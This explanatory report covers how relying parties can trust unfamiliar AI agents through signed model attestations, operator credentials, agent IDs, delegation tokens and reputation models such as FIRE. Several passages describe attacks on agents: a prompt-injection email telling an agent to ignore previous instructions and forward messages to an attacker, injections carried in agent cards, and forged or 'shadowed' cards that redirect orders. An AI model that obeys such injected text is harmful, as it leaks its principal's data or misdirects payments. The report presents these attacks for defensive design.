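# Model Provenance Attestations and Operator Credentials as Grounds for Trusting AI Agents

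## Agents, operators and signed claims

A model provenance attestation is a signed statement that identifies the AI model, version and configuration used to run an agent or produce an output. An operator credential is a signed statement that links an agent to the person or organisation running it. Both are meant to help someone decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar AI agent (a language model together with the instructions, memory, tools and software that let it act).

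The ambition to have software agents find one another across companies goes back three decades, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026). Widely shared protocols for language-model agents are newer. In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for handing work from one agent to another. More than 150 organisations supported it by August 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026).

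Suppose a dental clinic uses a purchasing agent to restock its supplies. The agent needs 200 boxes of gloves and finds a wholesaler, Marlow, that the clinic has never bought from. Marlow's own agent offers the gloves at 10% below the usual price if the clinic pays in advance. Its first message contains two claims: that it runs a particular model from a well-known developer, and that Marlow operates it. What would make either claim believable, and what would the clinic gain if it were true?

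The clinic learns very little by asking the agent again. *STEMMA* (2026), a framework that uses adversarial prompts to test whether language models describe themselves consistently, collected cases in which a model claimed to come from another organisation. Most of the tested models claimed to come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did better, naming the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. But none gave its exact model name, and no operator in those trials was trying to mislead anyone, which an operator can do by adding one line to an agent's instructions that tells it what to answer.

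The agent's published description doesn't help much either. An A2A agent has an agent card, a small file at a fixed place on a web domain that gives the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. Ghumare's sample card has a field for the organisation that provides the agent but none for the model. That fits the protocol's premise that the other agent's model, memory and tools are hidden. In *AI Identity*, a survey of the standards in this area, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that operators write these cards themselves and that no third party vouches for the model behind the agent.

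Suppose both claims are true. If Marlow runs the agent, the clinic has a company to complain to, perhaps one with a trading history and some assets, but that doesn't guarantee Marlow has the gloves in stock. If the claim about the model is true, the clinic can look up what the developer has published about that model and rule out a cheaper substitute. But Marlow wrote the instructions the model follows when selling gloves, and the developer has probably never seen them.

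### The parties and the parts

This section distinguishes five roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. The developer trained the model. The operator configures and runs the agent. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for in a given task. Marlow is both operator and principal of the selling agent, but if the clinic rents its purchasing agent from a software firm, the clinic is that agent's principal and not its operator. The other two roles involve credentials. A credential is any signed, checkable statement about an agent or its operator. The issuer signs the credential and so vouches for its content. The relying party checks it and decides whether to go ahead. Here the relying party is the clinic, although Marlow may want to check the buyer too.

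Several of these parties must contribute to produce a useful credential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks model developers to supply verifiable provenance for their models and to signal when changes such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) require a new attestation. It leaves the companies that build agents to provide the systems that issue credentials. It asks cloud platforms to provide environments that those credentials can be bound to, so that a stolen credential won't work elsewhere.

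The agent also has parts, and different people control them.

| Part | What it is | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | The developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Usually the operator |
| Memory | Notes and records carried over from earlier work | Builds up in use, partly from what strangers send |
| Tools | Services the agent can call, such as email or a stock database | The operator, sometimes the principal |
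| Surrounding software | The program that feeds the model its input and carries out the actions it proposes | The operator or a supplier |

Engineers often call the surrounding software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes operational configuration in the harness and distinguishes the harness from the environment in which the agent works. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, also includes the instructions in the harness. The system prompt still deserves its own row because an operator can rewrite it in a minute without changing anything else.

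Anthropic notes that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, so a well-trained model can still fail if it is carelessly configured. Marlow could run the same weights under the instruction "quote only stock we hold" or under "always say we have it", and an attestation of the weights would be the same in both cases. Otsuka and colleagues say that two deployments of the same weights share one identity at the level of the model, however differently they behave. A reader of any credential therefore has to check which rows of the table it covers.

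### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns any file, from a single word to the full weights of a model, into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, while even a small change to the file gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. So anyone who has the hash of a model's weights can test whether a copy is that exact model.

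A digital signature links a claim to its signer. The signer creates it with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check it using only the mathematically linked public key.

The arithmetic of one common scheme, RSA, fits into a paragraph if the numbers are absurdly small. Let Marlow's public key be the pair 33 and 3, and its private key 7. Marlow writes an agent card, and suppose the card's hash is 4 (a real SHA-256 hash, written as a decimal number, runs to as many as 78 digits). To sign, Marlow raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That 16 is the signature, and it travels with the card. The clinic's software hashes the card for itself and gets 4. It then raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The result is 4 again, so the signature is good:

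4⁷ mod 33 = 16 (signing)  
16³ mod 33 = 4 (checking)

If a thief alters the card in transit so that orders go to his address, its hash changes, say to 5. The signature still yields 4, so the check fails. To sign the altered card, he would need the private key. With numbers this small, he could find it in a minute by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. In real use the number has more than 600 digits, and nobody has a practical way to factor it.

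Before hashing a real agent card, the software puts it into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that two copies with the same content give the same hash (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*, part 2). Ghumare also cites a write-up by the security company Palo Alto Networks on the thief's trick, known as "shadowing", in which a card imitates a trusted one and changes only the address.

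The thief would do better to write a card in Marlow's name and sign it with his own key, which would produce a valid signature for that key. Whether the clinic detects the forgery then depends on where it got the public key. A card's signature may include a web address for fetching the key, but this doesn't help if the thief supplied the address. In the worked example in the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, the checking software has the key in advance, along with a list of the signing algorithms it may accept.

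The clinic can't collect keys in advance from every wholesaler, but it can use public-key certificates. In a certificate, a third party signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to Marlow, so the clinic needs only the third party's key. A fourth party may certify that key, and so on up to a root key that the clinic's software already holds. The software checks each link in this chain of trust the same way it checks the card. Nobody vouches for the root key. Someone, often a software supplier the clinic has never thought about, decided to trust it.

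Each party in the chain must also have the right to vouch for the next. *A2A Trust* (2026), a proposal for certifying agents, considers an agent whose certificate wrongly allows it to issue further certificates. The agent can create child agents and certify them itself, without sending a request to the registry that was supposed to check them. The mistake is hard to detect because all the signatures are valid and every chain verifies.

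### Valid and true

*Digital Signatures*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two assurances that a signature gives: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signed data to a third party as evidence, and that the signatory can't easily disown it. But a valid signature doesn't make a claim true. If Marlow signs "200 boxes in stock" when the warehouse is empty, the clinic still won't get its gloves, though it can prove that Marlow wrote the claim, which may help in a dispute.

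*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a draft World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for digital credentials, states this limit explicitly: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." (By May 2025 most of the documents in this family had become finished standards, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025).) The draft requires the relying party to handle verification and validation separately. Verification covers the credential's form, its signature and, where the issuer provides one, a status check that can show whether the credential is still current. In validation, the relying party judges whether it trusts this issuer for this claim. For example, it may trust a register of medical wholesalers to confirm that Marlow holds a licence, but not to confirm which model an agent runs.

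So a credential's worth depends on what the issuer did before signing. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposed identity scheme for agents, makes the issuer responsible for checking an agent's claims. It includes a sample of the resulting credential, with a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use, and a hash labelled as a dataset's. The hash begins with e3b0c44, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The sample is only an illustration and the value is presumably a placeholder, but a real credential with that hash would pass every signature check.

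### Four questions about a stranger

The clinic wants to know who operates the selling agent, what it is running, what it is authorised to do, and how it will behave. These are separate questions, and the clinic can get a good answer to one and a bad answer to another.

Even inside the company that runs an agent, it is often unclear who is behind it. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated their agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, an outsider cannot tell which one acted. A credential naming Marlow as operator would answer the clinic's question, provided the issuer had checked that Marlow exists and controls the agent.

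Decentralised identifiers are a W3C standard for identities that don't depend on any one platform's login system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that they do not ensure that an agent presenting a credential is the same as when the issuer signed it. For example, Marlow could obtain an honest attestation in March and switch to a cheaper model in April, and the signature would still be valid. One attempted solution is trusted hardware, which can sign a report of the code it has loaded.

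Marlow worries more about authorisation than the clinic does. The purchasing agent may match its credential exactly and still have no permission to spend £900. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that decentralised identifiers do not verify legal authority to act either. It treats the Agent Payments Protocol as the exception among current approaches, because the user signs a mandate recording what the agent may do, and the agent presents it to the payment service.

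The remaining issue is behaviour, which matters most to the clinic. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) covers it in a separate document. The identity credential covers who is acting and with what delegated authority, while a "profile" contains a bounded claim about reliability. This split makes sense because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

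Someone else may also take control of the agent partway through a task. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone other than its principal. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching its user's inbox opens an email that tells it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. An agent card can also contain an injection, since its descriptions end up in the other agent's input, and a signature on the card only confirms that the text was not altered. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a hijacked agent's token is still correctly signed and the hash of its model still matches.

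Any answer about how an agent will behave is therefore a forecast, and a signed claim can at most be evidence for it. Weighing such evidence alongside an unfamiliar agent's record and reports from others is a problem older than language models. Researchers on software agents built trust models that combine several sources to address it.

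## The role and certificate components of a trust model

One such model is FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt built at the University of Southampton for open multi-agent systems. In these systems, software agents with different owners come and go, and nobody controls them all. The three presented the model at a conference in 2004, in *FIRE*. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (2006), their fuller journal account, changes several details that matter here.

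FIRE has separate components for roles and certificates. A provenance attestation belongs mostly in the role component, despite looking like a certificate, and this placement limits what it can contribute.

### Four sources of evidence

In FIRE, the buyer's agent rates a deal afterwards by recording the two parties, the deal, the aspect it is judging (such as price, quality or delivery) and a value from −1 (absolutely negative) to +1 (absolutely positive). A trust value is the rating the buyer should expect next time, which FIRE estimates from four sources.

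*Interaction trust* comes from the buyer's own past ratings of the seller. The clinic has none for Marlow.

*Witness reputation* comes from other buyers' ratings, which the clinic's agent has to find by asking its acquaintances. Those who have never dealt with Marlow refer it to acquaintances of their own. In the 2006 experiments each query went to two acquaintances at a time, and a chain of referrals stopped after five links.

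*Certified reputation* comes from ratings that the seller itself presents. Marlow asks each customer for a signed rating after a deal, stores it, and shows a selection to the next stranger, much as a job applicant supplies references. The signatures stop Marlow from altering the ratings. In *Certified Reputation*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) add this source because direct experience takes many interactions to build up, and witnesses have their own interests and may not share what they know.

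*Role-based trust* comes from rules about what to expect of a certain kind of seller. It is the only one of the four components that needs no record of the seller's conduct.

Marlow will show only its best references, so the 2004 paper recommends assuming that they overstate its performance. Marlow can also choose which jobs to take, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Twenty glowing references for ten-box orders give the clinic little evidence of how Marlow would handle an order for 200.

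### Role rules

A role rule has five parts: the buyer's role, the seller's role, the aspect in question, the expected value and the rule's influence, from 0 to 1. (The journal version swaps the order of the last two.) One example in the 2004 paper is

(buyer, seller, quality, −0.2, 0.3)

An agent with this rule weakly expects an ordinary seller's goods to be slightly worse than agreed. Another rule gives government sellers a quality value of 0, meaning they deliver what they agreed, and an influence of 0.9. Under a rule in the journal version, an agent expects complete honesty from a team-mate, with the value and influence both set to 1.

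When several rules apply, FIRE averages their values, weighting each by its influence:

role trust = Σ(influence × value) / Σ(influence)

Σ means the sum over all the rules that apply. Suppose the clinic has two rules about delivery. One covers registered wholesalers and has value 0.2 and influence 0.3. The other covers agents that run an attested model from a well-known developer and has value 0.5 and influence 0.6. Marlow fits both, so its role trust is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.4.

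The clinic, or whoever set up its agent, made up all four of those numbers. Huynh and his co-authors say they know of no general method for computing trust from a relationship, so they leave the rules to the agent's owner.

### Reliability and the overall value

One rating of +1 and ten ratings of +1 have the same average, but the ten deserve more confidence. FIRE therefore attaches a reliability between 0 and 1 to each source's trust value. For ratings, it calculates this reliability by multiplying a measure of their quantity by a measure of their agreement.

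In the 2004 version, quantity is the number of ratings divided by a chosen threshold, up to a maximum of 1. Agreement is 1 minus half the average distance of the ratings from their mean. Suppose the threshold is eight and Marlow presents four equally weighted references for delivery, two with ratings of 1.0 and two with ratings of 0.8. Quantity is 4/8 = 0.5. Each rating is 0.1 from the mean of 0.9, so agreement is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. The reliability of the references is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

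The 2006 version replaces the threshold with a curve. Each rating has a weight that starts at 1 and halves every five rounds of the simulation. With the default settings, quantity equals 1 − (½)ˢ, where S is the sum of the weights. One fresh rating gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and four give about 0.94.

The 2004 version also has the owner set the reliability of role trust by hand, while the 2006 version of FIRE computes it from the rules, weighting each rule by its influence. Contradictory rules therefore lower the reliability. The clinic's two rules would give a reliability of about 0.43.

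FIRE then combines the four sources. Each source has a fixed coefficient W for its general importance, and multiplying W by the reliability of that source's current value gives a working weight w:

overall trust = Σ(w × trust value) / Σw  
overall reliability = Σw / ΣW

The 2004 experiments set W to 2 for interaction trust, 4 for role trust, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. The journal version lowers the role coefficient to 2 and keeps the others. In both papers, direct experience outweighs witnesses, and references have the lowest weight because the seller picks them. The journal version justifies a high role coefficient on the grounds that role rules contain knowledge of the environment, but neither paper explains the choice of 4 or 2. With the 2004 numbers, a rule entered by the clinic's software supplier could count for twice as much as the clinic's own dealings with Marlow.

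### What the experiments tested

Both papers test FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of a single service and 500 consumers in each group. The groups differ only in how they choose a provider. After each interaction the consumer gains between −10 and 10 units of utility, depending on how well the provider performed, so a group with a better trust model should gain more utility.

In 2004, Huynh and colleagues tested references by comparing a group that used interaction trust and witness reputation with one that also used certified reputation. The group with references earned 1.5 units more on the first interaction and stayed ahead for 44 interactions, until the other group had learned enough to catch up. After that, the group with references occasionally fell slightly behind, which Huynh and colleagues attribute to providers showing only their best ratings.

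The journal version repeated the comparison in a harsher market.

| | 2004 conference version | 2006 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary, intermittent and bad providers | 10, 55, 25, 10 | 10, 40, 5, 45 |
| Coefficient for role trust | 4 | 2 |
| Gain from references, first interaction | 1.5 units | 1.21 units |
| Duration of the lead | 44 interactions | The whole reported run |

By the tenth interaction in the 2006 test, the group with references was earning 5.89 units and the group without them 2.57. The exact size of the first-interaction gain deserves less weight than the overall pattern, because the full FIRE group earned 0.71 on its first interaction in this test but −0.16 in another experiment in the same paper with the same mix of providers.

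So references help a buyer most at the start, when it knows nobody, which is the clinic's position. But every agent in these simulations reported honestly, an assumption the authors call unrealistic for an open system. They also mention that a seller and its referees might collude to inflate ratings. Huynh's doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), later added a way to estimate how credible witnesses and referees are and a method for adjusting FIRE's parameters as conditions change.

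Neither paper tested the role component, because role rules are usually specific to one domain. That is a fair reason to omit it from a general-purpose simulation, but the omission means that FIRE's good results don't show whether role rules work, and a credential would enter the model through those rules.

### Ratings and descriptions

A FIRE reference might read, "Hillside Surgery rated Marlow's agent 0.8 for delivery on order 1172." A provenance attestation might read, "Marlow's agent runs this version of this model." A third party can sign either statement, and the clinic can check both signatures in the same way. But the formula for certified reputation averages ratings, and the clinic can't get a rating from an attestation that only identifies a model.

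Huynh and colleagues make the same distinction. In a footnote to the journal version, they classify other things a seller might present, such as its identity, a performance award or the title of authorised dealer, under role-based trust, because a buyer needs knowledge of the field to work out what they imply about performance. They also describe an earlier system by Mass and Shehory, from 2001, in which an agent could present a certificate stating "agent X was developed by IBM". This certificate, which is close to a modern provenance attestation, triggered rules that placed the agent in a role with a preset level of trust.

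An attestation can do the same in FIRE. The clinic's second rule applies only to agents that run an attested model, and a valid attestation meets that condition. The clinic still chooses the expected value of 0.5, and justifying that number would take evidence that the signature doesn't provide. A signed test result is the closest modern equivalent of a FIRE reference because, unlike the attestation, it contains a measurement.

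Role rules matter most for a newcomer. A provider that has just joined has no references, witnesses or shared history with anyone, and the journal version acknowledges that FIRE then has no evidence to use. It suggests joining a scheme that vouches for its members, as a car dealer becomes a manufacturer's authorised dealer, so that other agents' role rules recognise the title. The analogy fits some credentials better than others. A manufacturer has presumably looked at the dealership it authorises and can withdraw the title, whereas a developer that attests to its model's weights may never have heard of Marlow.

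An attestation can also tie ratings to the right agent. A FIRE rating names the agent it concerns but has no field for the model behind it. If Marlow switches to a cheaper model, its old references still match its name. In one of the 2006 experiments, each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching to a completely different pattern of performance, and FIRE users' average gain settled at about 4 units, compared with about 6 in a stable market. FIRE adapted as new ratings displaced old ones, so some consumers had to have bad experiences first. With an attestation that names the model version, the clinic could learn of a change before it places an order.

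*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), on payments between AI agents, recommends this kind of link, arguing that an agent's identity should bind its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour. Sorting ratings by version, however, leaves fewer for each one. If Marlow has four fresh references but only one concerns the current model, the quantity measure in the 2006 formula drops from about 0.94 to 0.5. The clinic then has to decide how much of the old record carries over, and this decision recurs because developers often release new versions.

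Work on language-model agents makes the same division. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) observes that decentralised identifiers establish identity but not behavioural reputation, and that web certificates authenticate domains but not conduct. It studies ERC-8004, a protocol on the Ethereum blockchain that keeps separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and the validation of their work. An agent can be registered in one transaction, but it needs customers to build a record of good conduct. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) found that early users of ERC-8004 had registered many agents but that the richer evidence was concentrated in a small subset.

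### When a failed check raises trust

This example applies the whole formula to Marlow, using the 2004 coefficients. The clinic has no experience of Marlow and has found no witnesses, so those two sources have a working weight of zero. Role trust is 0.4, and we assume the clinic's owner has set its reliability at 0.5. The references average 0.9, with a reliability of 0.475.

Role weight: 4 × 0.5 = 2  
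Reference weight: 0.5 × 0.475 = 0.2375  
Overall trust: (2 × 0.4 + 0.2375 × 0.9) / 2.2375 ≈ 0.45  
Overall reliability: 2.2375 / 7.5 ≈ 0.30

Then the clinic's software tries to verify the attestation and can't. The owner responds by cutting the reliability of role trust to 0.1.

Role weight: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4  
Overall trust: (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2375 × 0.9) / 0.6375 ≈ 0.59  
Overall reliability: 0.6375 / 7.5 = 0.085

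Trust has gone up from 0.45 to 0.59 because a credential failed.

The arithmetic is correct. Overall trust is a weighted average of 0.4 from the rules and 0.9 from the references. The failed check reduces the weight of the 0.4, so the average moves towards 0.9. The references' share of the total weight rises from 11% to 37%, although nothing about them has changed. FIRE treats the failed check as missing information, not as evidence against Marlow. If the references had averaged less than 0.4, the same failure would have lowered trust.

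The choice of coefficients doesn't explain this either. With the 2006 set and the same inputs, trust rises from 0.50 to 0.67 while reliability falls from 0.225 to 0.080. Trust also ends up slightly higher than when the attestation was good if a failed attestation removes the second rule altogether instead of only weakening role trust. Only the wholesaler rule then remains, with its value of 0.2, and overall trust is 0.46 with the 2004 coefficients and role reliability still at 0.1.

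The drop in reliability warns only buyers who check it. Consumers in the 2006 simulation chose the provider with the highest trust value, except when they were trying out unknown providers. A consumer following that rule would prefer the Marlow with the failed credential to an identical Marlow with a valid one. A seller that understood the rule might do better to present no credential.

The clinic shouldn't conclude that Marlow has become more trustworthy. Its estimate now rests mainly on opinions that Marlow selected. A simple precaution is to set a minimum reliability and ignore any trust value below it. Another is to multiply trust by reliability, which has the effect of counting missing evidence as neutral. That gives about 0.14 before the failure and 0.05 after it, so the order comes out right. (This repair is not part of FIRE.)

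Neither precaution accounts for the cause of the failure. An issuer's server may be down for an hour, or somebody may have forged the attestation. A forgery is strong evidence against Marlow, and the clinic should refuse to deal however good the references look, so an average is a poor way to decide.

### Gates and scores

Policy engines make such decisions without averaging anything. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) described an early policy engine, PolicyMaker, in *Decentralized Trust Management*. They objected to certificates that only link a public key to a name, because the program receiving the certificate still has to work out what the named person may do. PolicyMaker links keys directly to permitted actions. For example, a company could let one key sign purchase orders up to $500 alone and up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns.

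A program that uses PolicyMaker gives it the local policy, the credentials the other side presented, and a description of the proposed action. A separate program has already checked the signatures. PolicyMaker then looks for a chain from the local policy to the requesting key in which every link permits the action. It returns yes, no, or extra restrictions that would make the action acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, company policy requires three directors to sign any purchase order up to $1,000,000. The policy trusts a security key to set that rule, and a personnel key certifies which keys belong to directors. An $800,000 order signed by Jack, Joan and Matt has the three signatures it needs.

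Blaze and colleagues made trust monotonic in this system: each credential can only add to what its holder may do, so losing one never gives the holder more rights. If Marlow's attestation were a condition of paying in advance and the check failed, advance payment would be refused however good the references were. Monotonicity makes negative information harder to express, since no credential can take away a right. The paper's solution is to require a fresh certificate from a revocation service alongside the original, so that a revoked key fails because it lacks a current certificate.

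Huynh and colleagues thought policy engines were of no use for their problem. They argued that such engines protect a resource from people who shouldn't have it, whereas an agent choosing a supplier needs protection from unreliable suppliers, and certificates of identity don't predict reliability. They were right that a policy engine can't rank suppliers. If ten wholesalers satisfy the clinic's policy, PolicyMaker gives the clinic no way to tell which will deliver on time. But the worked example shows that a trust score can't replace the credential check. The clinic would do best to check its required credentials first and compute trust only for the sellers that pass.

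Some current designs combine the two. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a system from MolTrust, Kroehl's own company, which keeps an agent's identity, authorisation and record of behaviour separate and computes a trust score from the record. The sample authorisation caps the value of a transaction and requires the other party to have a trust score of at least 60. The score is an input to the authorisation check, and a missing identity credential can't raise it. Someone still has to choose the minimum score, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats that choice as the essence of trust. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the private threshold a delegator sets for each task. The clinic might accept a lower score for a box of gloves than for a ventilator.

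### Six grounds for trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares recent protocols for AI agents and sorts their grounds for trust into six categories. The examples and last column in the table below apply this scheme to Marlow and to FIRE, which predates the scheme by two decades.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Place in FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A verifiable credential from a third party or from the agent's own side | A trade register's credential for Marlow | Condition of a role rule |
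| Claim | A description the agent gives of itself | Marlow's agent card | None, unless the owner writes a rule for it |
| Proof | A cryptographic check | A signed hardware report of the model loaded | Condition of a role rule |
| Stake | Collateral that a party can lose | A deposit Marlow forfeits if the gloves don't arrive | None |
| Reputation | Evidence of past conduct | Other clinics' ratings | Interaction, witness and certified components |
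| Constraint | Limits on what an agent can do | A spending cap on the clinic's agent | None |

The same statement can fall into different categories depending on its source. "This agent runs model M" is a claim on Marlow's agent card and a brief in a credential that an auditor signs. It is closer to a proof when it comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area in which trusted hardware runs code. Each step makes the statement harder to fake but doesn't add a rating, so in FIRE it remains a condition for a role rule.

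FIRE's own references do not fit neatly into one category of the scheme. A signed rating that Marlow carries has the form of a brief but the content of reputation. The categories partly describe how evidence is delivered and partly what it is about. A relying party needs to know both, because a perfectly formed credential may still be about the wrong thing.

FIRE leaves out stake and constraint because it only forecasts performance. A deposit might make Marlow more careful, but it will more certainly compensate the clinic if the forecast is wrong, and a spending cap limits the loss whatever Marlow does. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lets developers choose between grounds for trust according to what is at risk. For a low-stakes task such as ordering pizza, feedback from past clients may be enough. For a high-stakes task such as medical diagnosis, developers can have others stake money and redo the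 work, or ask for a cryptographic proof or a TEE's report. An advance payment for 200 boxes of gloves falls between these, and a deposit from Marlow might let the clinic decide faster than any trust score would.

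## Agent IDs and operator credentials

References, role rules and deposits depend on the clinic knowing which agent it is dealing with and who operates it. An agent is harder to identify than a company or a van because its operator can copy it, restart it or split one conversation into two within seconds.

### What an ID refers to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system. The *system* is the model plus the software that runs it. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one interaction history. If Marlow's selling agent negotiates with forty clinics in separate sessions, there are forty instances of one system.

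Chan and colleagues assign IDs to sessions because sessions on the same system can behave differently. One of Marlow's forty sessions may have read a prompt injection while the other 39 are fine, and a warning about the whole system wouldn't tell a clinic whether it was dealing with the affected session. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which links that aircraft to its own maintenance and incident history.

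An ID contains an identifier and some attributes. The simplest identifier in the paper has two parts, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to the instance. The attributes could cover past incidents, test results, the system prompt or the instances that this one created. The paper suggests starting with the system's published documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the instances that created this one and those it created.

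When an agent calls a web service, its operator can include the agent's ID in the request. The agent can also send the ID with each message to another agent, and a chat window can place it behind an icon for people to view. The operator could also put the ID in a watermark or in the file's metadata for people who come across a picture or text later, though a determined user may be able to remove either.

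An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one in a reputable company's name, or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. An encrypted connection prevents tampering in transit, and a signature exposes an invented ID. To stop an attacker from using a genuine ID, the signature has to cover both the ID and the agent's output. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, point out that any later edit to the output then breaks the signature. Even if the clinic's software only reformatted the dates in Marlow's quote, the check would fail.

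A valid ID can contain outdated information. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the public document on the model's testing and risks. An ID that linked to that card would have described an older version.

The operator of a spamming agent doesn't want it to be traceable, so Chan and colleagues consider how others could press operators to adopt IDs. Governments could require banks to collect IDs when agents make large transactions. Web services could limit requests from agents without IDs, and large companies could avoid dealing with such agents. Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way, partly because browsers warned people about sites without them. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they want agents without IDs to keep some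 access. Marlow needs less outside pressure than a spammer, since an unknown seller gains from any evidence it can show.

### Delegating authority

This kind of ID describes an agent, but Marlow also wants to know whether the clinic has authorised the purchase. South and colleagues address this with two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give one online service limited access to another without sharing a password, so a calendar service could, for example, read a person's flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds sign-in. An OpenID Provider, such as Google, checks who the user is and issues a signed ID token with information about them.

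South and colleagues keep that user ID token and add two more. The agent-ID token contains a unique identifier for the agent and, where useful, its documentation, abilities and limits. The delegation token, which the user signs, authorises the agent to act for the user. It includes the agent's permissions, an expiry date or an address for checking whether the token has been revoked, and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

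To set this up, the clinic's practice manager signs in to the provider, registers the purchasing agent and signs a delegation token. When the agent places an order, Marlow can check the tokens with the provider. A thief couldn't combine the manager's delegation token with his own agent's ID token, because the hash wouldn't match. Since the agent has its own token instead of the manager's password, Marlow's records show that the agent placed the order on her behalf.

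The agent's limits can matter as much as its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment. It bases a diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had included the text-only limit, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

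Permissions can describe a task ("restock the treatment rooms") or resources ("use this supplier list, and this card up to £900"). South and colleagues argue that structured rules about resources should come first, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone has tricked the model. For example, a payment service can refuse a £901 charge without checking what it is for. However, a hijacked agent could still spend £900 on the wrong supplies.

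Most people would rather describe permissions in plain English, so in South and colleagues' design a language model translates the description into rules, which the user reviews. For example, a user allows access to the folders about "projectAlpha" but not to financial ones, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". If a folder called "misc" also contains financial records, the user has to notice that the rule doesn't cover it. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may miss such errors, and that people who see too many approval requests start granting them without reading.

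Their design also requires separate sign-ins at different services, and the OpenID Provider can see which services the agent visits. Verifiable credentials avoid a central provider, but there is less ready-made software for renewing and revoking them. The paper suggests combining the two, for instance by placing a verifiable credential inside the agent-ID token.

### From issue to revocation

Suppose Marlow applies to the register of medical wholesalers for an operator credential that links its selling agent to Marlow Ltd. The register looks the company up in official records, confirms that the applicant is authorized to act for it, and tests whether Marlow controls the web domain where the agent runs.

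Marlow's server then generates a key pair and keeps the private key, preferably in a chip that won't export it. The server sends the register the public key and a signature made with the private key, which shows that Marlow isn't claiming someone else's key. The register signs a statement containing the company's name and number, the agent's identifier, the public key, an expiry date and an address for checking whether the credential is still valid.

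Marlow shows this credential to every customer, so anyone can copy it. The clinic therefore has to check that the agent it is talking to controls the private key. Its software picks an unpredictable number, called a challenge, and asks the agent to sign it. With Marlow's toy key from earlier (public key 33 and 3, private key 7) and a challenge of 5, the exchange is:

5⁷ mod 33 = 14 (the agent's answer)  
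14³ mod 33 = 5 (the clinic's check)

A thief who recorded this exchange could send 14 the next day, but the clinic's challenge would then be 8, for which the right answer is 2. The check would fail because 14 still gives 5. Real challenges are long enough that they practically never repeat.

The agent should sign the clinic's name along with the challenge. Otherwise an attacker could pose as Marlow to the clinic and as a customer to Marlow, then relay the clinic's challenge to Marlow and Marlow's answer back to the clinic. An agent that makes many requests can skip the separate challenge and sign each request's address, its time and a one-off number. Some of the newer token formats that Otsuka and colleagues survey work this way.

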